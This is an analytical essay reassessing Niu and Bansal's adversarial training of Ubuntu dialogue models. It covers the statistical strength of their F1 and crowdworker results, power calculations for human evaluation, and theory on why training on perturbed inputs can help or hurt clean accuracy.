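The hand-designed mix of 2019 is the closest thing to a repeat of the combined training of 2018. It scored 0.21 points lower on Activity F1 and 0.18 lower on Entity F1. The edits differed between the two, so chance may explain only part of the gap. If chance explained all of the gap in Activity F1, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.15, though this is a very rough estimate because it comes from only two runs.

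Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs *n* that each kind of training needs:

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference in scores. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If σ is 0.15, one run of each kind would be enough to detect a gain as large as the combined model's 0.80. Detecting Random Swap's gain of 0.48 would take about three runs of each kind, and detecting Generative-level Paraphrasing's gain of 0.17 would take about 17. If σ were twice as large, these numbers would be about four times higher.

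The gains from Random Swap are also more convincing because they appear on both models. Reranking-RL, whose baseline came from a separate training run, improved by 0.69 for activities and 0.66 for entities. All five edits raised VHRED's scores, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a single baseline that was low by chance would make them all look helpful. That baseline probably wasn't unusually low, though, since the Should-Change models ended up close to it after further training.

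### Did the model need to be fooled?

If the training helps because clean inputs contain similar noise, as Niu and Bansal suggest, we might expect the edits that hurt the model most to help most in training. The table shows three changes in VHRED's Activity F1. The first column of figures is the change when the normally trained model receives edited instead of clean messages. The second is the improvement on edited messages after training on them, and the third is the gain on clean messages.

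| Edit | Effect on the normally trained model | Improvement on edited inputs | Clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Swap | +0.16 | +0.37 | +0.48 |
| Stopword Dropout | −0.45 | +0.74 | +0.35 |
| Data-level Paraphrasing | −0.56 | +1.01 | +0.38 |
| Generative-level Paraphrasing | −1.69 | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| Grammar Errors | −0.34 | +0.33 | +0.11 |

Training VHRED on Generative-level Paraphrasing recovered 1.64 points on rewritten messages but hardly improved its score on clean inputs. Training on Random Swap improved the score on clean inputs slightly more than the score on swapped ones.

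The more damaging edits tended to improve performance on clean inputs less. The rank correlation between damage and gain is −0.3 for VHRED's Activity F1 and −0.6 for its Entity F1. For Reranking-RL, which was trained on four of the five edits, both correlations are −0.8. This is only suggestive, because with four edits a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur by chance about one time in six.

The damage an edit does is also an imperfect measure of how well it exposes over-sensitivity. Generative-level Paraphrasing sometimes changes what a message means, so part of the drop in score comes from the recorded reply no longer fitting. Training on such pairs teaches the model some wrong answers, which could explain the small gain on clean inputs. Random Swap did change VHRED's replies without significantly lowering the F1 scores, though it changed them less than Generative-level Paraphrasing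 did. Niu and Bansal measured the similarity between the average word embeddings of the replies before and after each edit, where 1 means the same average, and found 0.71 for Random Swap and 0.40 for Generative-level Paraphrasing.

The results fit data augmentation better than hardening against attack. Data augmentation means creating extra training examples by modifying existing ones, and the modified examples need not be difficult for the model. They may help by making individual conversations harder to memorise, which is a form of regularisation. Niu and Bansal called the method data augmentation in 2019. The perturbations would be the cause of the gain under either explanation, but if the explanation is data augmentation, a developer would have no reason to look for the edits that fool the model most often.

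### What a higher F1 score can prove

Even if the perturbations did raise the scores, the gains are small. A reply scores 50 out of 100 if it and the reference each contain two activities and have one in common. Replacing one zero-scoring reply in every hundred with such a reply would raise the average by 0.5, slightly more than Random Swap did.

A model can get that extra match by giving better advice or by mentioning common verbs more often. Serban and colleagues published precision and recall separately, which helps to show whether a model is choosing its verbs better or using more of them. For the original VHRED, activity precision was 6.43 and activity recall was 4.31. The 2018 paper reports only F1 and omits the length of the replies, so it's impossible to tell whether the choice of verbs or their number changed.

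In the 2019 experiments, the controller's search aimed to raise F1, which was also the measure used to show that the search worked, and the baseline had no comparable search. A fairer comparison would spend the same effort on tuning ordinary training, for example by trying different learning rates and stopping points. For the 2018 models, Niu and Bansal do not explain how they chose the saved starting point or the number of extra epochs. If they tried several values and kept the best, the adversarially trained models had more chances to get a high score than the baseline.

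## Do the human evaluations confirm the improvement?

The human evaluations only partly confirm the improvement. In blind comparisons, people preferred replies from VHRED trained on all five Should-Not-Change edits to replies from the normally trained VHRED, by 49 choices to 28. Judges in 2019 had a similar preference for VHRED trained on automatically chosen edits. For single edits, the 2018 study was too small to tell a modest improvement from chance, and its judges probably couldn't tell whether the technical advice was right.

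### The 2018 judgements

Niu and Bansal collected 100 comparisons for each of eight adversarially trained versions of VHRED. In each comparison, a single paid online worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two replies to the same clean input, one from the normally trained VHRED and one from the adversarially trained version, in shuffled order. The worker picked the reply with the better "dialogue quality" or called a tie. Workers had to be in the United States and have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Niu and Bansal did not run this evaluation on Reranking-RL.

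In the table, a win means the judge preferred the adversarially trained model. The last two columns leave out ties and are calculated from the published counts.

| Edit used in training | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins as a share of wins and losses | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five combined | 49 | 22 | 28 | 64% | 0.022 |
| Random Swap | 49 | 19 | 32 | 60% | 0.075 |
| Grammar Errors | 41 | 29 | 30 | 58% | 0.24 |
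| Antonym | 40 | 29 | 31 | 56% | 0.34 |
| Stopword Dropout | 45 | 19 | 36 | 56% | 0.37 |
| Generative-level Paraphrasing | 41 | 26 | 33 | 55% | 0.42 |
| Data-level Paraphrasing | 37 | 22 | 41 | 47% | 0.73 |
| Add Negation | 34 | 25 | 41 | 45% | 0.49 |

Niu and Bansal conclude that the adversarially trained models produced better responses on average, and note in a footnote that Data-level Paraphrasing and Add Negation were exceptions. They report no significance test for these judgements.

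### Which preferences could be chance?

The simplest check is a sign test, which ignores ties. For the combined training, that leaves 49 wins and 28 losses, or 77 judgements. If the two models were equally good, each judgement would be like a coin toss, and the expected number of wins would be 38.5, with a standard deviation of √77/2, or about 4.39. The actual number, 49, is 10.5 higher, or 2.39 standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, a gap at least that large in either direction has a probability of about 0.017.

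The bell curve is only an approximation with so few judgements. Adding up the exact coin-toss probabilities gives a slightly higher figure:

$$p=2\sum_{k=49}^{77}\binom{77}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{77}\approx 0.022$$

The row for the combined training adds up to 99, so either one judgement is missing or there is a misprint. If the missing judgement was a loss, p would be 0.031. For Random Swap, the exact p-value is 0.075, and no other edit comes close to significance.

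Making eight comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of the edits had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05. The usual (Bonferroni) correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which makes it 0.00625 here, and none of the eight p-values is below that. The argument that the combined model needs no correction because it was the paper's main result would be more convincing if the paper had named it as the main comparison before collecting the judgements.

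The losses are no more conclusive than the wins. Data-level Paraphrasing lost by 37 to 41, even though it had given VHRED a higher Entity F1 than any other single edit. But two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about three quarters of the time. The eight rows differ no more than chance would explain (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.31), so the judgements can't show which edits work best. The rank correlation between the gain in Activity F1 and the share of wins is only 0.36, but with this much noise it would probably be low even if F1 measured quality well.

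### Adding the rows together

The eight comparisons total 336 wins and 272 losses. If we treat these as 608 independent coin tosses, the p-value is about 0.01, which looks like good evidence that adversarial training helps in general.

But the judgements are probably not independent, because every comparison involves the same baseline model. The paper doesn't say whether the 100 inputs were the same each time. If they were, one poor baseline reply could account for eight losses.

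A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take the baseline's reply and the replies of two adversarially trained models to the same message, and suppose that each of the three is equally likely to be the worst. The baseline's reply is then the worst one third of the time, and loses both comparisons. Two independent coin tosses would both go against it only one quarter of the time. This works out to a correlation of 1/3 between the two judgements. With about 6.1 decisive judgements per input, the variance of the total rises by a factor of

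$$1+(6.1-1)\times\frac13\approx2.7$$

and the pooled p-value rises from 0.01 to about 0.11. The true correlation could be lower, since judges are inconsistent, or higher, since the adversarially trained models probably all started from the same saved model and may give similar replies.

The models trained on Should-Not-Change edits won 262 judgements and lost 200, while those trained on Should-Change edits won 74 and lost 72. This matches the F1 results for VHRED and, like them, is mild evidence against longer training as the explanation. But the Should-Change models had only 146 decisive judgements, so their 51% win rate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the true rate could be as high as the other group's 57%.

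### The 2019 judgements

In 2019, Niu and Bansal used the same procedure to evaluate the two versions of VHRED trained on edits that a controller chose. They compared each version with the normally trained VHRED and with VHRED trained on the hand-designed mix.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-agnostic controller vs. normal training | 48 | 23 | 29 | 0.040 |
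| Input-aware controller vs. normal training | 45 | 27 | 28 | 0.060 |
| Input-agnostic controller vs. hand-designed mix | 43 | 27 | 30 | 0.16 |
| Input-aware controller vs. hand-designed mix | 50 | 13 | 37 | 0.20 |

The paper describes both models as having "significantly more net wins" than the baseline. By the sign test, only the input-agnostic model's lead over the baseline is significant at the 5% level, and it isn't significant once that threshold is divided by four. Neither model's lead over the hand-designed mix is significant.

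Niu and Bansal ran the comparisons with normal training only as "sanity checks", but these comparisons are the best human evidence for the claim, considerably stronger than the evidence for any single edit. The two models together had 93 wins and 57 losses. Even allowing for a correlation of 1/3 from shared baseline replies, the p-value is around 0.01. The share of wins was 62% for both models, close to the 64% for the combined training of 2018. Three versions of VHRED trained on mixtures of edits have therefore beaten the normally trained VHRED by similar amounts, in two rounds of judging.

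The 2019 results suggest that the true preference for the hand-designed mix over normal training could be much weaker than the 64% from 2018. No judge in 2019 compared the two directly, but the other results allow an estimate. The input-agnostic model beat normal training by 48 to 29 (odds of 1.66) and the hand-designed mix by 43 to 30 (odds of 1.43). If preferences are consistent, the hand-designed mix should beat normal training by odds of 1.66/1.43, or about 1.15, which is a 54% share of wins. The input-aware model's results also lead to 54%. This estimate has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so it doesn't contradict the 2018 result.

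The human judgements also leave longer training open as an explanation, just as the F1 scores do, because they use the same baseline.

### How many judgements would be enough?

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a real difference. Researchers often aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people has a power of over 80%, but a study of 25 has only about 30%.

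For a sign test at the 5% level, the number of decisive judgements needed for 80% power is approximately

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q-0.5}\right)^2$$

where *q* is the true share of decisive judgements in favour of the better model. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power.

| True preference | Decisive judgements needed for 80% power | Power with 77 decisive judgements |
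|---|---|---|
| 65:35 | about 85 | 73% |
| 60:40 | about 190 | 38% |
| 55:45 | about 780 | 12% |

Judges called a tie in about 24% of the comparisons from 2018. At that rate, detecting a 60:40 preference would take about 250 comparisons, including ties, and detecting a 55:45 preference would take about 1,030. Niu and Bansal had 100 for each model, so their failure to find significant preferences for most single edits is very weak evidence about whether those edits improved the replies.

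Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 77 decisive judgements, a model needs at least 48 wins (62%) for its lead to be significant at the 5% level. If its true share were 55%, any significant result in its favour would put it at least 12 points above an even split, more than twice its true lead of 5 points. The 64% for the combined training could be such an overestimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 73%.

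Niu and Bansal's study was not unusually small for its time. Card and colleagues examined 117 human-rated comparisons of models from a major 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. Simulations based on several large sets of ratings suggested that the most common design, 100 items with three raters each, could reliably detect only large differences, of about a fifth of the rating scale. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, also gives 100 as the typical number of items, and notes that better models differ less often and in subtler ways, so evaluations need more judgements.

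Practice has changed only a little since then. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. The papers used a median of 170 items, and none used a power calculation to choose the number.

### What the judges could and could not assess

Niu and Bansal acknowledge that crowdworkers are usually not experts on Ubuntu. They describe their two measures as complementary because the workers judge whether a reply is natural and coherent, while the F1 scores measure its technical content.

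An earlier experiment shows how little ordinary crowdworkers understand of the Ubuntu chats. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016), people read part of a conversation and tried to pick the real next message from a set that included randomly drawn ones. Mechanical Turk workers with little or no knowledge of Ubuntu were right 53% of the time on the Ubuntu chats, compared with 66% on film dialogue. Unpaid volunteers with Ubuntu experience and university training in computer science scored 30% higher than these workers on the Ubuntu chats. Ten workers who claimed intermediate or advanced knowledge scored 52%, no better than the beginners, though the margin of error for such a small group was almost 10 points. Asking workers whether they know Ubuntu may therefore not be enough to find experts. Requiring an approval rate above 98% doesn't help either,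 since it mostly shows that someone completes tasks as instructed.

Unreliable judges make a real preference harder to detect. Suppose experts would prefer the adversarially trained model's reply in 60% of decisive cases, and a crowdworker agrees with them three times out of four. The crowdworker would then prefer that model in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of cases. Detecting the preference would take 780 decisive judgements from crowdworkers, compared with 190 from experts. Niu and Bansal used one judge per comparison, so they could not measure how often judges agreed.

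It is reasonable, up to a point, to argue that the two measures are complementary. A model that gained F1 by scattering package names through broken sentences would probably lose with the judges, so a win on both measures, as with the combined training, is better evidence than a win on only one. But neither measure shows whether the advice works. A fluent reply that mentions the right package but gives the wrong command can do well on both. The argument also makes the claim of improvement hard to test if agreement between the measures counts as confirmation and disagreement only means that they measure different things. The judges' result for Data-level Paraphrasing needs no such explanation, because it is well within the range of chance.

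The length of the replies may also have influenced the judges. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a chatbot that differed only in whether replies had a minimum length. When crowdworkers read conversations with the two versions side by side, 77% said they would prefer to talk to the one with longer replies. When workers rated each version separately, the advantage of longer replies was much smaller, at 55% to 58%. Longer replies may well be better, and workers often explained their choices with words such as "information" and "detailed". But Niu and Bansal don't report how long their models' replies were, so it's unclear whether length contributed to their results.

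Smith and colleagues tested five ways of collecting judgements, and none was best for every pair of models. Having workers choose between two replies at each turn of a live conversation worked very well when one model often made little sense in context. This method barely distinguished two chatbots that had the same training data but different sizes, while overall ratings at the end of each conversation did somewhat better. The versions of VHRED are also closely related, so choosing between pairs of replies may not have been the most sensitive method. Judging one reply at a time also misses faults that only appear over several turns, such as repetition.

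### Would another group of judges agree?

Nobody seems to have repeated either of Niu and Bansal's human studies, and attempts to repeat similar studies have run into problems. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) set out to repeat human evaluations from language research. They found 116 suitable papers, but fewer than 5% had enough public information to repeat the study. They emailed all 116 research teams, got replies for 39% of the papers, and obtained enough detail to continue with only 20 papers. They then chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five.

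*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) brings together later repeats from the same project, which gave mixed results. Like Niu and Bansal's experiment, one of the originals had judges compare the outputs of two programs on fewer than 70 items. The programs were summarisers, and there were four judges. In one repeat, the judges preferred the same program as in the original, and in the other they narrowly preferred its rival. In another experiment, people compared the outputs of four paraphrasing programs. Two repeats with 120 judges each ranked all four in the same order as the original.

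Across the project, experiments tended to give more similar results when repeated if they used more judges or asked for comparisons rather than ratings. Niu and Bansal asked for comparisons, but they don't say how many different workers took part, so one worker with unusual tastes could have judged a large share of the 100 items.

### What an adequate study would need

An adequate study would have judges compare replies from VHRED trained on the combined edits with replies from the missing control, VHRED trained for just as long on clean inputs. The replies would come from several training runs of each. The researchers should name this as the main comparison before collecting any judgements, and treat comparisons of single edits as exploratory.

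Detecting a 55:45 preference would take about 1,030 different inputs, most of which need only one judge. In the earlier example, where workers agree with experts three times out of four, taking the majority view of three workers would raise the observed preference from 55% to about 57%. That would cut the number of decisive inputs needed from 780 to about 410 but require more than 1,200 judgements. Money is therefore better spent on new inputs than on extra judges, as long as inputs are plentiful, as they are in the Ubuntu corpus. Perhaps 150 inputs should still have three judges each, to measure how often the judges agree.

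The judges should know Ubuntu, and the researchers should test their knowledge rather than rely on self-reports. Picking the real next message in a chat would be a good test, since people with Ubuntu experience do much better at it than beginners. Judges should answer separate questions about whether a reply is clear, whether it fits the conversation and whether its advice would work. The researchers could also run the commands from a sample of replies on a test machine.

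It is harder to decide whether to show judges the reply from the original conversation. Serban and colleagues showed it in their own study of the Ubuntu chats, where each evaluator saw 30 to 40 conversations. The original reply gives judges some idea of a correct answer, but it may lead them to mark down good advice that takes another approach. Judges who have passed the entrance test need this help less, so it is probably better to leave the reply out.

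Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single models depended heavily on the day they collected them, probably because different workers were available. Researchers should therefore collect judgements of all the models at the same time and limit how many any one person can make. They should also randomise the order of the two replies and record the length of each. Language models could add cheap extra judgements, but they have their own biases, including a preference for longer answers.

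Card and colleagues recommend statistical models that allow for differences between judges and between items. Here the statistical model should also allow for differences between training runs. They suggest estimating power by simulating many sets of judgements with a known preference, analysing each set as planned, and counting how often the analysis detects the preference. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to treat ties.

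Finally, the researchers should publish the individual judgements and the instructions, and report how they recruited, trained and paid the judges. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine descriptions of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text. Only 18.7% mentioned training them and 34.1% made the guidelines available, and studies that evaluated models reported less than those that built datasets.

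## Why might training on perturbed inputs help or hurt on clean ones?

Training on perturbed inputs makes a model's output less sensitive to those perturbations. This helps on clean inputs if the model was responding to accidental patterns in its training data, and hurts if it was responding to useful information. Most of the theory concerns simple regression problems and image classifiers, so it can suggest why VHRED improved but can't prove it.

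### Random noise acts as a penalty

The simplest case has one input *x*, one output *y*, and a model that predicts *y* as *wx*, where training chooses the weight *w*. Suppose the training program adds random noise ξ to the input, with mean zero and variance *s*, and leaves *y* alone. The average squared loss on that example is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-w(x+\xi))^2\bigr]=(y-wx)^2-2w(y-wx)\,\mathbb{E}[\xi]+w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]=(y-wx)^2+s\,w^2$$

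The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty of *s* times the squared weight. A large weight amplifies the noise, so training produces a smaller one. Ridge regression uses the same penalty.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the general version for neural networks. There the penalty applies to the slopes of the network's outputs *y*ₖ with respect to its inputs *x*ᵢ:

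$$E_{\text{noisy}}\approx E+\frac{s}{2}\,\Bigl\langle\sum_k\sum_i\Bigl(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Bigr)^2\Bigr\rangle$$

*E* is half the average squared error without noise, and the angle brackets denote an average over the data. Noise also adds a term that multiplies the network's curvature by its prediction error. Bishop showed that this term is zero at the optimum, because a flexible network with plenty of data has errors that average zero at every input. He found a similar penalty for a logarithmic loss, which is closer to what dialogue models use.

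His derivation needs small numerical noise, and swapping two words is not a small numerical change. For squared loss, though, an exact identity covers an edit of any size. If the model outputs *a* for the original message and *b* for the edited one, and trains on both with the same target *y*, its average loss is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(y-a)^2+(y-b)^2\bigr]=\Bigl(y-\frac{a+b}{2}\Bigr)^2+\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

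Training therefore pulls the average of the two outputs towards the right answer, and pulls the two outputs towards each other.

Training can also penalise the difference between *a* and *b* directly, without requiring *b* to match the recorded answer. Liu and colleagues did this with BERT and found that it worked better than the usual worst-case method, especially where the recorded answer might be only one of several good ones, as is nearly always the case in dialogue.

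### The same noise can help or hurt

Suppose the true relationship is *y* = 0.5*x* plus random variation with variance 1, and the average of *x*² is 1. The variation in *y* stands for the accidents of the data. With *n* examples, ordinary training estimates the weight with an expected squared error of 1/*n*. Adding input noise of variance *s* divides the estimate by 1 + *s*, so the expected squared error becomes

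$$\frac{1}{n(1+s)^2}+\Bigl(\frac{0.5\,s}{1+s}\Bigr)^2$$

The first part is the chance error, which falls because the whole estimate shrinks. The second is a systematic error. At *s* = 0.2 the estimate averages 0.417 instead of 0.5, however many examples there are.

| Training examples | Error, ordinary training | Chance error with noise | Systematic error with noise | Total with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
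| 5 | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.007 | 0.146 |
| 44 | 0.0227 | 0.0158 | 0.0069 | 0.0227 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 0.0069 | 0.0083 |

Because the average of *x*² is 1, these figures also give the extra squared error in predictions on clean inputs. The same noise cuts the error by about a quarter with 5 examples, leaves it unchanged with 44, and quadruples it with 500.

With 500 examples, less noise would still help, but only slightly. The best noise variance in this example is 4/*n*. With 5 examples, a variance of 0.8 lowers the error from 0.200 to 0.111. With 500, a variance of 0.008 lowers it only from 0.00200 to 0.00198. When data are plentiful, there is little to gain from noise and it is easy to add too much.

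Whether half a million Ubuntu conversations are enough to prevent overfitting depends on how much the model has to learn. A large network can still memorise individual conversations. The usual sign is that training loss keeps falling while loss on new conversations stops improving. Niu and Bansal did not publish either loss, so it is unclear whether VHRED was overfitting.

### Worst-case noise is a harsher penalty

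If the perturbation δ is instead the most damaging one of size at most ε, the loss on one example is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\bigl(y-w(x+\delta)\bigr)^2=\bigl(|y-wx|+\varepsilon|w|\bigr)^2$$

The extra term, ε|*w*|, is now inside the square. Multiplying out the square gives the original squared error plus ε²*w*², which resembles the penalty for random noise, and 2ε|*w*||*y* − *wx*|, which is largest on the examples that the model predicts worst. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the version with many inputs.

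With a weight of 0.5 and a prediction that is off by 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 adds 0.05 to the loss, while a worst-case perturbation of size 0.45 adds 0.50.

Worst-case training can also make a model ignore an input altogether. Suppose every *x* in the example above is either 1 or −1, and data are unlimited. Once ε reaches about 0.56, the best weight is exactly zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.56 would only reduce the weight from 0.5 to 0.38.

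Weak worst-case perturbations may change nothing. A model with more parameters than examples can usually fit its training data perfectly in many ways. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that below a certain perturbation size, the perfect fit with the smallest weights is also the best solution under worst-case training. If "smallest" means the smallest sum of squares, ordinary training of a linear model from zero weights finds the same solution, so worst-case training would not improve performance on clean inputs.

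### Variety, invariance and natural errors

A simpler explanation for a gain is that editing creates more training data. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, attribute reported improvements on ordinary inputs mainly to the larger training set. But an edited copy is less useful than a new conversation because it adds no evidence about how people reply, only the assumption that the edit makes no difference.

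If that assumption is right, it is useful information, because the model no longer has to learn the invariance from examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where rotating a picture of a frog doesn't change its correct label. Training on randomly rotated and shifted photographs raised accuracy on ordinary ones from 94.6% to 95.1%. Training instead on the most damaging of ten rotations and shifts raised it to 95.0%.

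Training on tiny worst-case changes to pixels lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. The network was larger, but that is unlikely to explain an eight-point drop. The type of change evidently mattered more than whether a program had searched for the worst one. Random Swap is more like a random rotation than a tuned change to every pixel, so the poor results of adversarial training in computer vision are weak evidence against training with Random Swap.

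Niu and Bansal's explanation, that clean Ubuntu messages contain similar errors, also works in the regression example. Suppose the training inputs are exact, but the test inputs contain natural noise with variance 0.2. The best weight for the test inputs is 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417, because part of each input is noise. Training with matching noise gives that weight, while ordinary training gives 0.5. This gain remains as the training set grows.

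However, Ubuntu's training and test messages come from the same chat rooms. If the training inputs already contain the natural noise, ordinary training reaches 0.417 without added noise, and adding more lowers the value too far, to 0.357. Added errors could still help the model handle kinds of mistakes that are too rare in the training messages to learn from.

The results for single edits give this explanation mixed support. Grammar Errors resembles real mistakes more closely than the other edits do, yet among the Should-Not-Change edits it gave VHRED the smallest gain in Activity F1 and Reranking-RL the second largest. Random Swap gave both models the largest gain, although people mistype words far more often than they swap them. A direct test would split the clean test messages into those with and without natural errors and compare the gains. If Niu and Bansal are right, most of the gain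 should come from the messages with errors.

### When an edit changes the right answer

An edit that accidentally changes the meaning teaches the model a wrong answer, and even a few such edits can matter. Suppose 5% of the edits in the regression example turn *x* into −*x* but leave *y* alone. Even with unlimited data edited this way, the estimated weight is 0.45 instead of 0.5. The squared error of 0.0025 is larger than the error of ordinary training with 500 examples.

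Very strong worst-case perturbations cause a related problem, even if the labels are right. In the simplest two-class task that Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) study in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, a single measurement averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 2. A suitable weight is the largest positive one allowed, say 1. Worst-case training can shift each measurement by up to ε towards the other class. With their loss function, the best weight is then zero unless the average measurement in the training data, with the signs flipped for the second class, is more than ε from zero.

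| Largest shift ε | Average weight with 1 example | Average weight with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

When ε is 0.5, more data show more clearly that the measurement is useful despite the shifts. When ε is 1.5, a few examples may suggest by chance that the measurement is strong enough to use, but a hundred almost always show that it isn't, so more training data make the model worse on clean inputs. When ε is slightly below 1, the error on clean inputs can fall, rise and fall again as the training set grows.

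### Do robust models give up useful information?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known argument that a loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. In its example, a model must predict a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. There might be 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.04 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1.

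A single weak feature is right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its mean is 0.04 away from zero. That is four standard deviations, so the sign of the average is right more than 99.99% of the time. A normally trained model relies on this average.

A perturbation that can move every feature by 0.08 barely affects the strong feature, but it can turn the weak features' average from 0.04 into −0.04, which points to the wrong label. Worst-case training therefore makes the model rely on the strong feature alone, and its accuracy on clean inputs falls to 95%. More data can't help, because the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness comes from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy against such perturbations.

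The argument requires coordinated perturbations. Independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 on every weak feature would almost cancel out in the average, raising the average's standard deviation only from 0.01 to about 0.01003. Training on such noise would therefore not push the model to abandon the weak features. The theorem gives a reason to expect worst-case training to hurt performance on clean inputs, but it is little evidence about rule-based edits such as Random Swap.

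Real image classifiers do show a loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a model's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after a permitted perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, report accuracies that imply the following errors:

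| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| Worst-case | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |

Worst-case training minimises the sum of natural and boundary error, so it can raise natural error by 8 points if that lowers boundary error by 50 points. A developer who cares only about clean inputs would not want this trade-off.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that the loss is unavoidable. The two classes overlap in the example with 10,000 weak features, but real image classes seem not to, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy pictures. For any two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes, at least one pixel value differs by 0.21 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual perturbation changes each value by at most 0.031. They proved that a classifier can be perfectly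 accurate and also withstand the perturbations whenever the classes are far enough apart.

They blame the loss on training methods that fit the training images well but new images poorly. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap. On photographs of house numbers, the best robust method reached 95.2% accuracy on clean inputs, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of standard worst-case training only from 83.5% to 85.2%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

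A robust classifier can exist even when no training method can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial problems. Each problem has a classifier that withstands every permitted perturbation, and a simple method can learn to classify the clean inputs perfectly. But no learning method averages even 51% accuracy on perturbed inputs across the family.

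The argument from well-separated classes is also harder to apply to dialogue. "You need to install Ubuntu" and "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" differ by one word but need different replies. If the permitted edits include that change, a model that ignores it cannot reply well to both messages.

### Correct extra examples can mislead

Even an edit that always preserves the right answer can hurt performance on clean inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a model that has three inputs and three weights, where the true values of the first two weights are 1 and 0. The only training example has zeros for the first two inputs, so it provides no information about their weights. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets these two weights to 0.

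If we then add a correctly labelled example in which the first two inputs are both 1 and the third is 0, the right answer is 1, and the smallest weights that give it are 0.5 for each of the first two inputs. This makes the first weight more accurate but the second less accurate.

If both inputs have a mean square of 1, the expected squared error on clean inputs falls from 1 to 0.5. But if the second input has a mean square of 10, the error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10, or 2.75. The new information is correct, but favoring small weights when fitting it creates an error in the second input's weight, which that input's larger values magnify. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that extra examples can't do this harm if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, or if the data determine every weight.

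Their earlier example from 2019 shows the same effect with a staircase-shaped function. The correct output is flat near each whole number and jumps between them. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, so a straight line through the middle of the steps does well on nearly every input. Ordinary training fits this line from a few examples. Perturbed training also requires the same output slightly to either side of each example, so the model has to learn the steps. With 40 examples, it gets many of the unseen steps wrong, but with 25,000 it learns the whole staircase and does better than a model trained the ordinary way. If the correct output is the same everywhere, so that there are no steps to learn, perturbed training is better at every sample size.

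This objection also applies to random edits, since randomly sampled perturbations caused a similar loss in the staircase problem. Learning to answer scrambled messages could likewise use capacity that a dialogue model needs for ordinary ones.

The two research groups make opposite predictions about the effect of more data. In the example with weak features, the conflict persists however much data there is, so a gain with few examples can turn into a loss with many. In the staircase problem, training on perturbed inputs hurts at first, but the harm disappears as data accumulate. Experiments on images haven't resolved the disagreement. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with few examples and hurt with the full set. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it helped with few examples and made no difference with many, and they attribute the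 discrepancy to their choice of starting parameters. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial training hurt less as the training set grew.

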